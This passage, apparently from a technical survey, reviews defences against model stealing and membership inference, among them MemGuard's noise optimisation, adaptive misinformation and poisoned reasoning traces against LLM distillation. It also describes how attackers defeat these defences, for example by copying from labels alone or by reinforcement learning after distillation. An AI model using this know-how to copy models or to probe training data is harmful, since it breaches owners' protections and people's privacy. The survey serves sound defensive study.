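A defence that never changes the top label can't affect a thief who ignores the probabilities and trains only on that label. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this, and aimed to make the label-only attack the thief's best option. When thieves tried to reverse the perturbation or build it into their own network, their copies agreed with the original on at most 22% of CIFAR-10 images. A copy trained only on labels agreed on 78%, close to the 82% that a thief could reach without the defence.

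The claim that a thief may need up to 64 times as many queries compares this label-only attack with one that uses true probabilities. On MNIST, a copy trained on true probabilities needed 300 images to reach 97% agreement, while one trained on labels needed 19,200 to reach 96%. On CIFAR-10, labels required only four times as many queries, 19,200 instead of 4,800.

Orekondy and colleagues often found that copies trained on 50,000 full outputs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point from copies trained on 50,000 labels. The two results are compatible, because probabilities help most when the attacker can make few queries. Datasets with many classes are an exception. On the 200 bird species, using labels alone lowered the copy's accuracy by 23.4 points.

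Defences that sometimes return a wrong label do better against this thief. On CIFAR-10, the label-preserving version of prediction poisoning gave almost no protection, while the unrestricted version still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points. Adaptive misinformation also gives thieves wrong labels. Against this defence, a thief using Knockoff Nets did worse with labels alone than with full probabilities, but a thief who generated queries by perturbing a few real examples sometimes did better with labels alone.

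The central assumption of adaptive misinformation, that thieves lack relevant images, is weaker now that anyone can generate them. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.61% accurate, using 45,000 images from CINIC-10, another dataset with the same ten classes. Their copy reached 89.43% from labels alone. They also made images with a diffusion model, and a copy trained on 10,000 of these, chosen to be informative, reached 78.51%. They argue that a service which treats such queries as suspicious would also flag honest customers. They didn't test adaptive misinformation, so its detector might still recognise the generated images.

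Oliynyk and colleagues tested two other defences against label-only copying. One, by Grana, perturbs the inputs before the model classifies them. The other is a region-based classifier that Cao and Gong designed to resist adversarial examples. With both defences set to change about 1% of labels, the copy's performance usually fell by no more than 1%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that no current defence of this kind protects an image classifier from label-only attacks. Their tests support a narrower claim, because the tests left out prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation, and a defence that changes only 1% of labels can hardly mislead an attacker who relies on labels.

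### Noise against membership inference

Jia and colleagues proposed MemGuard, a defence that tries to fool the attacker's classifier. That classifier's input is the list of probabilities the service returns, so the service's owner can alter the list to make it an adversarial example.

The owner doesn't know which attack classifier the snoop uses, so the owner trains a substitute $g$, which estimates the probability that a record was in the training data. MemGuard aims to make this estimate 0.5, which gives no evidence either way. It doesn't aim to make $g$ wrong every time, because a snoop who knew of the defence could then reverse every answer.

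In the first phase, MemGuard looks for the smallest noise that achieves this without changing the label. It adds a vector $e$ to the logits $z$, so that softmax always gives valid probabilities, and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$|h(\mathrm{softmax}(z + e))| + c_2 \max\left(0,\ \max_{j \ne l}(z_j + e_j) - (z_l + e_l)\right) + c_3\,\|\mathrm{softmax}(z + e) - \mathrm{softmax}(z)\|_1.$$

Here $l$ is the predicted label and $h$ is the logit of the substitute $g$, so $h$ is zero when $g$ is 0.5. The three terms penalise a confident prediction by $g$, a change of label and a large distortion. The search stops when $h$ changes sign while the label stays the same. MemGuard then multiplies $c_3$ by ten and searches again for smaller noise. It repeats this until a search fails, then keeps the last noise that worked.

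In the second phase, MemGuard adds the noise with probability $\varepsilon/d$, where $d$ is the noise's L1 size and $\varepsilon$ is the average distortion the owner will accept, or always if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $d$. Suppose that $g$ gives a record a 0.9 probability of membership without the noise and 0.5 with it, $d$ is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. MemGuard then adds the noise with probability 0.25, and the average estimate falls to $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.8$.

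If MemGuard drew a new random number for every query, a snoop could defeat this defense by repeating the same query many times. The snoop would see two versions of the answer, one about three times as often as the other, and could work out that the more common one was true. MemGuard therefore derives its random number from a rounded version of the query, so the same record always gets the same answer.

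The defence works only if noise computed on the owner's substitute also misleads the snoop's classifier. This is plausible, since both classifiers learn to detect the same difference in confidence. Jia and colleagues tried substitutes of three sizes, and all gave similar protection against one attack network. The noise also misled a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. On the location data, an average distortion of about 0.8 left every attack they tested no better than guessing. These included two adapted to the defence. One trained its classifier on noisy probabilities, and the other rounded each probability to one decimal place.

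A snoop who knows a record's correct label can use a simpler test that MemGuard can't affect. The snoop guesses "member" if the classifier gets the record right and "non-member" if it gets it wrong. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the expected success rate is the average of the accuracy on training records and the error rate on new ones. The published accuracies of the three classifiers that Jia and colleagues defended give these rates:

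| Data | Neural network attack, no defence | Checking whether the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Places visited | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Hospital procedures | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Images of tissue | 62.9% | 63.5% |

The label test does about as well as the neural network does when there is no defence. MemGuard can hide what the probabilities reveal beyond the label, but these classifiers overfit so badly that the labels alone reveal membership. Only changing the classifier or its labels could prevent that, and such changes can make the classifier less useful. Jia and colleagues tested one alternative that combines several classifiers trained on separate data. Like MemGuard, it made the attack on the location data no better than guessing, but it changed 56.3% of the predicted labels.

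### What honest users lose

Customers often need a model's probabilities to be accurate. A clinic might send every scan with a top probability below 0.9 to a specialist, and the reverse sigmoid formula would cause an unnecessary referral in the 0.94 case above. On MNIST, the altered outputs of Lee and colleagues had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41 to the originals. MemGuard guarantees a limit on the average distortion, but a distortion of 0.8 moves 40 percentage points of probability from some classes to others.

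Returning only the label would keep the probabilities from a thief without giving customers false ones. Label-preserving defences are therefore useful only if the altered probabilities help customers more than no probabilities would. The evaluations measured distances between outputs but did not test whether customers made good decisions with the altered probabilities.

Adaptive misinformation leaves most answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, but it can give false answers to a customer with an unusual input, such as a scan of a rare condition. A low probability from the unaltered model would have warned the customer to check the answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest making the two networks' confidence levels look alike so that thieves can't tell which answers are false, but then customers couldn't tell either. They measured the model's accuracy on data like the training data, so the reported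 drop of under 0.5% excludes most of the customers affected.

### Reasoning that is hard to learn from

Developers can copy language models in a similar way, called distillation, by training a "student" model on text written by a "teacher". The most useful text is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that students have sometimes matched or surpassed their teachers at a fraction of the cost, but often lose the teacher's safety training.

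*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a way to make these traces poor training material. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token from a probability distribution. The method shifts this distribution towards tokens that should harm a student, while keeping the text likely under the original distribution. It estimates this harm with a proxy student, which plays the same role as the surrogate in prediction poisoning, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the estimate affects the choice of tokens. On two datasets, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary ones, when the teacher performed equally well in both cases.

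*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling can switch languages in the middle of an English problem or insert meaningless fragments, even when the final answer is correct. Such a trace would be useless to a customer who wants to check the reasoning. Garbled text may also alert a thief, who could discard the affected traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* therefore limits how detectable the poisoning may be and concentrates the poisoning on "thought anchors", the steps that matter most to the rest of the reasoning.

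Another approach is to rewrite the trace after the model has produced it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared this with antidistillation sampling and another defence, DOGe, on two tests of general knowledge. Both earlier defences lowered the teacher's accuracy, while rewriting raised it, by as much as 34.7% on the harder test, MMLU-Pro. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10% on that test, close to guessing. A gain this large for the teacher suggests that rewriting may also correct or complete the reasoning, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disguising the trace. Using a version of HotFlip, the gradient-based method for ranking replacements, to swap individual tokens gave little protection.

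These defences also have to work on students the owner has never seen. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 0.5-billion-parameter student. Both belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so this is a mild test of transfer, and a student from another family might respond differently to the same tokens.

The paper's main objection is that a thief can easily break the protection by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for reaching correct answers. This probably works because the training doesn't depend on the teacher's wording, so the student can unlearn bad habits it picked up from the traces. Correct final answers help this thief much as correct labels help someone copying a classifier, and the owner can't falsify them without also misleading customers. But reinforcement learning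 requires extra computation and problems whose answers a program can check, so poisoned traces may still make copying harder, especially for skills such as writing, where correctness is hard to score.
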